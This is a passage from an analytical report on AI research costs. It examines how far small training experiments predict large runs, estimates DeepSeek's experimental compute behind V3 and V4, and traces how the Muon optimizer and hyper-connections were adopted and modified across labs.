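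Mohri and colleagues estimated when the reversal would happen for the whole of Common Crawl, which has 240 trillion tokens in the version they used. They repeated the experiment with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, comparing unfiltered text with a single filtered version, RefinedWeb. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion and ten passes through one of 10 billion. Extending the trend in two different ways gave a crossover near 10^30 FLOP both times, which is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pre-training runs, by their estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

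That forecast is a very long extrapolation. The billion-parameter model needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach the crossover on the largest sample, nine orders of magnitude below 10^30. The two estimates agree closely, but both rely on the same measured crossovers, so any error in those would affect both. The experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models and synthetic data. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important wherever compute is scarce.

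For current training runs, then, a small experiment that favors filtering probably gives the right answer. The study supports the use of small experiments at least as much as it counts against it. Training on all of Common Crawl was not feasible, but the study found the reversal by shrinking the data along with the compute. In an ordinary ladder, the small runs never exhaust the available text, so they can't show what happens when a large run does. A small experiment can sometimes reproduce the conditions of a large run, if researchers know which conditions matter.

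### Whether researchers can replace compute

If small experiments predict gains at large scale, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with better researchers, who choose and design experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

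They estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, σ, which measures how strongly companies shift toward one when the other becomes relatively more expensive. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and more or better researchers can sustain progress with a fixed amount of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. If σ is zero, labor and compute are useful only in fixed proportions.

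The price of computation fell sharply over the period compared with researchers' wages, and companies used far more compute per employee. In the baseline model, Whitfill and Wu treat that as a sign of substitution and estimate σ at 2.58. Their alternative model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute:

number of experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x is the benefit of extrapolation, so x is 1,000 if a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest models. Because the largest models have grown so fast, each near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computation has become cheaper. With this model, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 yearly observations therefore imply either that researchers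 can easily replace compute or that they can hardly replace it at all, depending on the model.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that research used several times more compute than the final runs. The baseline estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say their checks all gave similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes.

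Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute will become a bottleneck, and Epoch AI calls the argument suggestive but its evidence shaky.

The formula makes the disagreement between Davidson and Josephson more precise. If x grows in proportion to the largest training runs, laboratories can keep learning from experiments of the same absolute size, and the second model turns into the first. If x stays fixed, experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. In Tian and colleagues' test, runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP correctly predicted the result of a run 17 times larger. Predicting a 10^25 FLOP run from runs of up to 10^20 FLOP would require an x of 100,000.

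## What DeepSeek's papers reveal about its experimental budget

DeepSeek has described its experiments in enough detail for outsiders to compare them with its final runs. The best known of those runs produced V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, which DeepSeek reported training for about $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final run, though many readers took it as the cost of building a model close to the best in the world. DeepSeek's papers also describe a good part of the work that came before that run.

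### The $5.6 million final run

DeepSeek (2024), in its technical report on V3, counts the cost in GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

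The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the total is an estimate of what the computing time was worth, not an actual bill. DeepSeek also states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data."

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported are plausible for a model of V3's size. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the reported hours, each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 35 percent of an H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general cost formula to V3 and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. Its estimate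 of the hours is about a tenth lower than DeepSeek's figure, and its estimate of the cost is lower mainly because it assumes cheaper computation. The reported cost of the final run is therefore credible, but it does not show how much the experiments cost.

### The ablations behind V3

DeepSeek reports large ablations for three of V3's methods. The first, multi-token prediction, trains the model to predict the next two tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues had published a version of it earlier in 2024.

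The second is a way of sharing work among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The routing network may otherwise send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest almost untrained. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the program lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

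The third method, FP8 training, does most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but rounding errors can spoil the training.

DeepSeek tested each method by training pairs of models, one with the method and one without, at two sizes, about 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters. The table below gives the compute for each pair, calculated with the 6ND formula. For the FP8 models, DeepSeek gives only the total number of parameters, so the calculation assumes they had as many active parameters as the other models of their size.

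| Method and size | Active parameters | Tokens per run | Compute for the pair (FLOP) | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.2% |
| Multi-token prediction, large | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.1% |
| Load balancing, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.2% |
| Load balancing, large | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.4% |
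| FP8, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.2% |
| FP8, large | 20.9 billion | about 900 billion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 6.9% |
| All twelve runs | | | 6.2 × 10^23 | 19% |

At the speed of the final run, the twelve runs would have taken about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million. The largest run, with 230 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, used 3.4 percent as much compute as V3's pre-training. The whole cluster could have finished it in about two days.

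The total may be slightly too high, because DeepSeek doesn't say whether the tests shared any runs. The first two methods have different baseline scores, so their eight runs must be separate. But the 16-bit models in the FP8 test could also have served as baselines for one of the other methods, which would reduce the total to about 16 percent of the final run. On the other hand, the table leaves out some smaller experiments, such as a comparison of three load-balancing methods in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, for which DeepSeek doesn't give the amount of training text.

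The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report also describes a failed experiment with a simpler way of rounding numbers to 8 bits, in which blocks of 128 by 128 values share one scale. DeepSeek applied it to the gradients that carry corrections back through the network. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning its loss rose out of control. That run took around 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the final run, and let DeepSeek find the problem before it could affect V3 itself.

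Another fault could be detected without a training run. H800 chips keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers, and the error grows with the width of the model. DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2 percent by multiplying two random matrices, then changed its software to do the additions more precisely. An engineer who suspects this problem can measure it in moments, even though it gets worse with scale.

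The paired runs show what the large tests added to the small ones. Each table cell gives the score without the method, then with it. Bits per byte is a version of the loss, so lower is better. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction: bits per byte | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
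| Multi-token prediction: HumanEval | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| Multi-token prediction: MMLU | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| Load balancing: bits per byte | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 |
| Load balancing: HumanEval | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 |
| Load balancing: MMLU | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 |

Multi-token prediction made almost no difference to the loss at either size, so researchers using a scaling ladder that measured only loss would have rejected it, although its gain on programming problems was already clear in the small models. Load balancing improved the loss slightly at both sizes, but its gain on HumanEval appeared only in the large models. HumanEval has just 164 problems, so a gain of six points means ten more correct answers. Both methods raised the small model's MMLU score and slightly lowered the large model's, and DeepSeek still adopted them.

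With FP8, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit baseline at both sizes. In all three cases, the large runs mostly confirmed the small runs' results.

Other researchers had already published work on multi-token prediction and FP8 training, so DeepSeek's tests of these methods give some idea of how much compute a copier still needs for validation. The eight runs took 13 percent as much compute as V3's pre-training. The four FP8 runs took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice what Barnett attributes to the experiments in the earlier FP8-LM paper. DeepSeek had changed both methods considerably, so it was partly testing its own work. A developer that copied the methods exactly might need less compute.

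### Earlier models as test runs

The twelve runs include no tests of V3's two main architectural features, DeepSeekMoE and multi-head latent attention, because DeepSeek had tested both in earlier models. DeepSeekMoE is V3's mixture-of-experts design, and multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text.

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to more of them, so that the model could combine experts in more ways. They also sent every token to some shared experts. They first tested the design in models with 2 billion parameters, about 0.3 billion of them active, trained on 100 billion tokens. Each run took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The design reached a loss of 1.808, against 1.867 for a model of the same size using GShard, an older mixture-of-experts design. GShard needed experts 1.5 times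 as large to match it.

At around 13 billion parameters, the new design clearly beat a GShard model with experts 1.5 times as large, which suggests that its advantage grows with scale. A developer with a few dozen chips could have seen the first signs of this trend.

Dai and colleagues then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, using 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. It performed about as well as DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with 40 percent of the compute. But it did worse on multiple-choice tests, scoring 45.0 on MMLU against the ordinary model's 48.2. The team attributed this to the new model's smaller attention layers, which had 0.5 billion parameters against 2.5 billion in the ordinary model. The earlier tests on 2-billion-parameter models had not included MMLU, so they could not have revealed this weakness.

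DeepSeek next trained a set of models with about 140 billion parameters on only 245 billion tokens. The main one took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost the same as the 16-billion-parameter model, because it had eight times as many active parameters but was trained on an eighth as much text. It matched an ordinary 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5 percent of the compute, and a version with half as many active experts did so with 18.2 percent. These figures imply compute-equivalent gains of 3.5x and 5.5x, up from 2.5x in the 16-billion-parameter test.

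The increase is less certain than it looks. The 67-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, so it used its compute inefficiently. The larger mixture-of-experts model also scored lower on MMLU, with 39.4 against the 67-billion-parameter model's 45.1.

DeepSeek later dropped some findings from its small models. At 2 billion parameters, Dai and colleagues got losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 with one, two and four shared experts. These differences are so small that choosing two may have been little better than a guess. When they scaled up, they kept the ratio from the model with two, which was one shared expert for every three chosen by the router. DeepSeek-V3 has one for every eight.

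In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which had 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. Its training text came to 8.1 trillion tokens, according to its paper, so the final run took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 31 percent of V3's total. V2 combined DeepSeekMoE with latent attention. An ordinary Transformer with V3's 128 attention heads would store 32,768 numbers for each token in every layer. Latent attention compresses these into 576, from which the model reconstructs what it needs. As with multi-query attention, the saving can be calculated from the model's dimensions, but only training can show whether the compression makes the model worse. By the time it trained V3, DeepSeek considered both DeepSeekMoE and latent attention "thoroughly validated".

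V2 was a product as well as a test, so most of its compute doesn't belong in V3's experimental budget. But it gave DeepSeek evidence from a complete run with nearly a third of V3's compute, which would have been a very large amount to spend on a separate experiment. V3 also took its minor settings from V2. DeepSeek later used multi-token prediction unchanged in V4, on the grounds that V3 had validated it. A developer that releases a series of models can therefore do part of its validation with execution compute, but a newcomer that trains a single large model has no earlier runs to rely on.

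### A fault in hyper-connections

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so the original signal can pass through the whole network unchanged. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, replace this single path with several parallel streams, and a small matrix of learned values mixes them at each layer. The mixing adds very little computation and lowers the loss.

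Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, tested this idea at DeepSeek by training three models with 27 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens: one with ordinary connections, one with hyper-connections and one with modified hyper-connections. About 12,000 steps into the 50,000-step run, the loss of the model with plain hyper-connections jumped unexpectedly. Nothing in the original method stops a mixing matrix from amplifying the signal, and the amplification multiplies from layer to layer, peaking at about 3,000 times across the network.

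A short calculation shows why a small model might hide such a fault. The 27-billion-parameter model has 30 layers with two mixing steps each. If every step amplified the signal by 14 percent, 60 steps would multiply it by about 2,600. The team's 3-billion-parameter model has only 24 steps, and the same 14 percent would multiply the signal by about 23. (This is an illustration, since Xie and colleagues report the amplification only for the larger model.)

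DeepSeek's remedy is to force the values in each mixing matrix to be non-negative, with every row and every column adding up to 1. Each step then takes weighted averages of the streams, which can't amplify the signal however many layers there are. The program only approximates these constraints, and amplification peaked at a factor of about 1.6. The modified model finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary one, and the method adds 6.7 percent to training time.

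Plain hyper-connections beat the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks despite the jump in the loss. A developer whose largest model had 27 billion parameters could have benefited from copying the published method unchanged. The flaw mattered to DeepSeek because it was going to train much larger models.

The runs in Xie and colleagues' main comparisons used 3.0 to 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, about 1 percent of the compute in V3's final run. Each 27-billion-parameter run used about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which at V3's speed would take 5,300 GPU-hours and cost roughly $11,000. Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, and found that the advantage shrank only slightly as compute increased. They mention further "in-house large-scale training experiments" that support the result, but don't say how large these were.

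### V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek adopted the modified connections in V4, a pair of models it released in 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek trained Flash first, it completed a full test of the new design using a quarter of V4-Pro's compute.

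V3's pre-training went smoothly, with no need to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but the V4 report (DeepSeek, 2026) describes sudden jumps in the loss during pre-training. Going back to an earlier version helped only temporarily. The team found that the jumps always occurred together with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the routing network seemed to make these values worse.

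DeepSeek found two remedies for sudden jumps in the loss. One is to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the routing and the rest of the network don't react to each other at once. This makes training about 20 percent slower, so the software switches it on only for a time after a jump. The other is to cap certain values inside the experts at 10. DeepSeek reports that both work but says it doesn't fully understand why.

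This is the best evidence in DeepSeek's papers that some faults appear only at large scale. The company had years of experience with mixture-of-experts models and had just removed a different source of instability in tests with 27 billion parameters, but it still ran into trouble with models of this size. V4 also had a new optimizer and new attention layers, so scale may not have been the only cause. DeepSeek doesn't give the size of the runs in which the jumps first appeared. It applied the cap throughout the training of both models, which suggests that it discovered the need for it in earlier runs or abandoned attempts. Any such runs would have used compute beyond the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

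The V3 report gives the GPU-hours and dollar cost of training in its introduction, but the V4 report gives neither figure in its introduction or training section. At V3's training speed and price per GPU-hour, V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million, and V4-Flash about 2 million GPU-hours and $4 million. These estimates are rough because V4 trained on much longer passages and perhaps on different chips.

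DeepSeek (2026) followed V4 with V4.1-Flash, and the introduction to that report doesn't give a cost either. The main network has 552 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. Training involves predicting tokens as well as reading them, so 16 billion is probably the right number for the 6ND formula. That gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 45 percent of V4-Pro's total.

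DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, before fine-tuning, is comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming. That would be a gain of a little over 2x within a year, though the company credits better data for part of it. DeepSeek also describes the model as a starting point for further scaling, so V4.1-Flash may do for its next large model what V2 did for V3.

### How close the tests came to the final runs

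The table compares the smallest and largest published tests of each method with the first very large run that used it.

| Method | Smallest test (FLOP) | Largest test (FLOP) | Final run | Largest test as share of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^24 (V2) | V3 | 31% |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.9 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^22 | V3 | 2.1% |
| Load balancing | not given (1 billion parameters) | 7.2 × 10^22 | V3 | 2.2% |
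| FP8 training | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | V3 | 3.4% |
| Modified hyper-connections | 1.4 × 10^20 | 6.5 × 10^21 | V4-Pro | 0.07% |

Davidson's example of a near-frontier experiment uses 1 percent of a laboratory's compute. If the threshold is instead about 1 percent of the final run's compute, DeepSeek ran near-frontier tests of every method it introduced in V3. The largest was about twice the size of Josephson's example of a mid-scale test, which uses two hundred H100s for a week. This supports the view that a developer needs sizable experiments before it can trust a new method in a large run.

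DeepSeek's papers give less support to the claim that the developer needs large experiments to find the method. The smallest DeepSeekMoE test used about 1/18,000 of V3's compute, and the smallest test of the modified connections used about 1/67,000 of V4-Pro's. Both tests correctly indicated that the method would help. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, the benefit of extrapolation was in the tens of thousands for these two methods, though DeepSeek had stronger evidence from larger runs before it relied on either.

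The large tests also don't prove that DeepSeek had to run them. The large pair of load-balancing tests used 4.4 percent of the final run's compute. If a failure would have wasted the whole run, the pair was worth running as long as it lowered the chance of failure by more than 4.4 percentage points. A developer could reasonably run such tests even when it expects the small-scale result to hold.

The papers are also a biased sample. DeepSeek published tests of methods it went on to use, and these had usually done well in small models. If a method looked useless at 10^20 FLOP but would have been excellent at 10^25, DeepSeek probably dropped it early and never wrote about it. Methods that did well in small tests but failed in large ones would also be missing, except for the few failures the papers mention. We can therefore learn from the papers that small tests can find good methods, but not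 how many they miss.

### What the papers leave out

DeepSeek's papers contain signs of experiments they don't report, so the published runs are a minimum. Dai and colleagues briefly mention a 7-billion-parameter model with multi-query attention that did badly on multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek decided which parts of V3 to leave in higher precision "after careful investigations" that it doesn't list. It also increased the share of mathematics and code in V3's training text and added languages, without reporting experiments on the mixture. Such experiments can use a lot of compute, as they did for Ai2's Olmo 3.

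Computing time is only part of the cost. The V3 report lists well over a hundred people under research and engineering, and the $5.6 million doesn't include their salaries or the time that chips spent idle between experiments.

Other developers' records suggest what the missing compute might amount to. The table applies their ratios to V3, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Basis for the estimate | R&D compute apart from the final run, as a multiple of it | Cost |
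|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's twelve published ablations | 0.19x | $1 million |
| Ai2's pre-training experiments for Olmo 3 | 2.2x | $12 million |
| MiniMax's spending | 3.4x | $19 million |
| Z.ai's spending | 7.1x | $40 million |
| OpenAI's spending | 9.4x | $53 million |

The last three rows come from Denain and Wu's estimates for whole companies, including work on other models, so they probably overstate what a single model required. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, estimated in January 2025 that the pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the reported compute, or $11 million to $22 million. His estimate agrees with Ai2's ratio, but he may have drawn on experience there, so the two can't be treated as independent.

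DeepSeek's known hardware sets a loose upper limit on its experimental budget. In a full year at V3's training speed, the company's 2,048 H800s could have done nearly seven runs the size of V3's pre-training. High-Flyer also had about 10,000 older A100s, according to Yu's 2023 interview, and Dai and colleagues used both kinds of chip. Together, the two sets could have done about 17 such runs in a year if nobody had needed them for trading, serving users or anything else.

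Some outside estimates are far higher. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In an essay published the same month, Dario Amodei valued the same number of chips at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from American labs'. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. Neither estimate comes from DeepSeek's accounts, and because both rely on the same number of chips, they don't confirm each other.

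A fleet of 50,000 chips would provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run used 0.6 percent of that. The rest did not necessarily go to discovery, because developers keep chips for several years and use many of them to serve customers, and some of the 50,000 may have arrived after DeepSeek trained V3. Spending on hardware is therefore a poor measure of what any one model cost to develop.

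Even by the lower estimates, the $5.6 million that some people cite as the price of catching up with the leaders is too low for a newcomer. It covers V3's final run but not the ablations, earlier models and years of training experience that made the run succeed. A copier can avoid much of that work by using DeepSeek's papers. If DeepSeek's other R&D used two to four times as much compute as the final run, a copier that repeated only the final run would use 20 to 33 percent of the original total. It would also have to do its own validation, and repeating DeepSeek's tests of multi-token prediction and FP8 training alone would add compute equal to 13 percent of a final run.

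## What copying has saved and what a copier still pays for

Published accounts are detailed enough to trace some methods from one developer to the next and see what each still had to spend. The best example is Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek adopted for V4. In about two years, it went from a small team's experiments to some of the largest open-weight models, and the developers that adopted it repeatedly had to change it.

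### The Muon optimizer

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. The change that an optimizer makes to a matrix is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the others, and Muon evens this out. Any proposed change M splits into three parts:

M = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon sets all the strengths to 1, which leaves U × Vᵀ, so the weak directions get as much of each update as the strong ones.

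Keller Jordan and six colleagues described the method in a 2024 blog post, *Muon: An Optimizer for Hidden Layers in Neural Networks*. In one of their larger tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Muon matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one benchmark after 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. If the GPUs ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the Muon run used about 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in V4-Pro's final run.

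Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, took the next step in early 2025. Plain Muon has two problems in larger runs, as *AdaMuon* (2025) explains in proposing a later variant. The parameters can grow beyond the range in which a common 16-bit number format is precise. Muon also needs a different learning rate from Adam, which developers still use for parameters outside the matrices. Moonshot dealt with the first problem by adding weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. For the second, it multiplied the update to an m-by-n matrix by

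0.2 × √max(m, n)

If all the singular values of an m × n update are 1, its entries have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n). That is about 0.03 for a square matrix 1,024 wide but only 0.012 for one 7,168 wide, so the same learning rate has less effect in a wider model. Multiplying the update by 0.2√max(m, n) makes the typical size 0.2 at any width. This is close to the size of Adam's updates, so the two optimizers can share a learning rate.

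Moonshot compared Muon with AdamW in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and reported a gain of about 2x, though poor tuning of AdamW probably inflated that figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest of these runs would have taken about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The company then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as the experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws.

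Even this did not make Muon safe for a much larger run. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on its next open-weight model, describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the final run took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 29 times as much as Moonlight. While scaling up, Moonshot found that attention scores could grow out of control. These scores determine how much each token draws on the others, and a Transformer calculates them by multiplying a "query" from one token by a "key" from another. Moonshot reports on its Kimi website that this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW.

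The usual remedies did not solve the problem. One of them, query-key normalization, keeps queries and keys at a fixed size. It doesn't suit the latent attention that Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek, because a model with latent attention never fully reconstructs its keys when it generates text. Moonshot therefore invented QK-Clip, which checks the highest score in each attention head after a training step. If the score is above a threshold, QK-Clip shrinks the parameters that produce that head's queries and keys. For example, if the threshold is 100 and the highest score is 400, halving both sets of parameters brings the score down to 100. K2 then completed pre-training without any sudden jumps in the loss.

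Moonshot could see the fault in a model smaller than K2. Moonshot's report shows attention scores passing 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of K2's final run. So finding the fault may not have taken much compute by Moonshot's standards, but it took a larger model than most university groups could train.

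*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of attention failures during low-precision training, provides some outside evidence for this type of remedy. Clipping queries and keys rescued training in both test runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Another intervention, applied at the same point in training but to a later stage of the attention calculation, left the losses at 6.45 and 8.07.

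When DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, it took weight decay and the rescaling from Moonshot, changing the rescaling factor from 0.2 to 0.18. The rescaling let it reuse its AdamW settings, which saved some tuning. DeepSeek didn't need QK-Clip, which Moonshot had developed, because V4's new attention layers let it avoid the same problem by normalizing queries and keys directly.

DeepSeek also changed the central calculation. Finding the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeatedly applying a formula that changes each singular value s to

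a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

DeepSeek does eight steps with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. These coefficients quickly raise small singular values to a useful size but don't make them settle at 1, since each step would turn a singular value of exactly 1 into 0.70. DeepSeek therefore adds two steps with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. The first turns 0.70 into 0.97, and the second brings it to 1.00.

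The software took further work. Developers normally save memory by cutting each matrix into pieces and storing them on different chips, but Muon has to work on the whole matrix at once. For the parameters outside the experts, DeepSeek wrote a program that assigns whole matrices to chips so that each chip has a similar amount of work. A later copier may avoid much of this programming, because NVIDIA now includes Muon in its training software. In NVIDIA's own tests, including one that trained Kimi K2 on 256 chips, Muon was very slightly slower than AdamW.

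In its V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek also describes splitting the query and key matrices by attention head and applying Muon to each head separately, because different heads may need different corrections. DeepSeek reports that this worked better than treating all the heads as one matrix, and that Z.ai's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed the same advantage. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by outsiders, lists the technique among that model's features.

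| Step | Who ran it | Compute (FLOP) | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language-model tests, 2024 | Jordan and colleagues | about 10^20 | The method |
| Moonlight, 2025 | Moonshot | 1.0 × 10^23 | Weight decay and rescaled updates |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Moonshot | 3.0 × 10^24 | QK-Clip |
| V4-Pro, 2026 | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | More exact updates, no need for QK-Clip |
| V4.1-Flash, 2026 | DeepSeek | 4.3 × 10^24 | Separate updates for each attention head |

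The last four rows are models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released, so most of the compute in the table would count as execution compute. Together the runs form a scaling ladder that no single developer paid for. When DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, it already had evidence from Moonshot's K2, a complete run with 31 percent as much compute. DeepSeek had got similar evidence for V3 by paying to train V2 itself.

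Muon may also have saved DeepSeek much more compute than went into the experiments that made the saving possible. If Muon gave V4-Pro the same 1.3x gain as in Jordan's test, training to the same loss with AdamW would have taken another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly as much as K2's entire final run and about 28 times as much as Moonlight. Nobody has measured the gain at V4-Pro's size, and smaller comparisons suggest it could be lower.

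Jordan's team found Muon with eight chips, which is evidence against the view that finding important methods takes near-frontier experiments. But the team's results didn't show how to use Muon in a trillion-parameter model. Moonshot had to find and fix faults in runs that Jordan's team could not have afforded. Epoch AI suggests that a smaller company might take this on before a leader does because a company short of compute has more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it, while a leader loses more if a risky method ruins a very large run. However, the leading American companies don't disclose their optimizers, so they may have tried Muon or something like it earlier.

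### How Moonshot reused DeepSeek-V3's design

Moonshot also copied most of K2's architecture. *Kimi K2* describes a mixture-of-experts model with latent attention, similar to DeepSeek-V3, and Moonlight had already used much the same design. K2's final run took about 90 percent as much compute as V3's, so Moonshot could rely on a published run of nearly the size it was planning.

It changed two parts of the design after testing them on scaling ladders. V3's router can choose from 256 experts in each layer and K2's from 384, as *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) notes. Both use eight for each token. K2 has more experts because, according to an online summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K2*, a model with 48 times as many experts as it uses needs 1.69 times less training compute for the same performance than one with eight times as many.

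That 1.69x overstates what Moonshot gained by changing V3's design, which already had 32 times as many experts as it used for each token. If the saving grows as a power of this ratio, going from 32 to 48 saves only about 1.13x. Moonshot got most of the benefit by copying DeepSeek.

The second change halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Moonshot found that doubling the heads would lower the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent, but could increase the compute needed to generate text by 83 percent when the model was working with 128,000 tokens. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, getting the same reduction in loss from more training would take about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much training compute. Moonshot accepted the higher loss because it was designing K2 for agents, which carry out long tasks and have to work with a lot of text at once.

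A copier has to repeat some tests even when the original paper is correct. V3's 128 heads may have been a good choice for DeepSeek, but Moonshot could not learn from the V3 report how many heads would be best for a model that would mostly process very long inputs. Moonshot's experiments on the number of experts were closer to ordinary search, since it was looking for a better design than the one it had copied.

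The most visible saving is in large-scale validation. DeepSeek's test model, V2, used 31 percent of V3's compute, while Moonshot's corresponding model, Moonlight, used only 3.4 percent of K2's. Moonshot may have had other large models that it never described, so the difference only suggests how much copying saved. Moonshot still had to run its own scaling experiments, do the work on attention scores, supply its own training data and complete the whole of K2's final run.

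### An outside test of hyper-connections

DeepSeek's modified hyper-connections provide a different kind of evidence because another group has tested them in detail. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of the design produce its benefit. Most of them worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University or Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company.

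Hyper-connections mix several parallel streams between layers, the part DeepSeek restricted. They also let each layer learn how much to read from each stream and how much of its output to write back. Zhang and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with each part removed or replaced, at 15 billion parameters (1 billion active) and 30 billion (2 billion active). The scores are averages over five benchmarks for the 15-billion-parameter models and fourteen for the 30-billion-parameter models.

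| Design | Loss, 15 billion | Average score, 15 billion | Loss, 30 billion | Average score, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connections | 1.678 | 52.4 | 1.579 | 59.3 |
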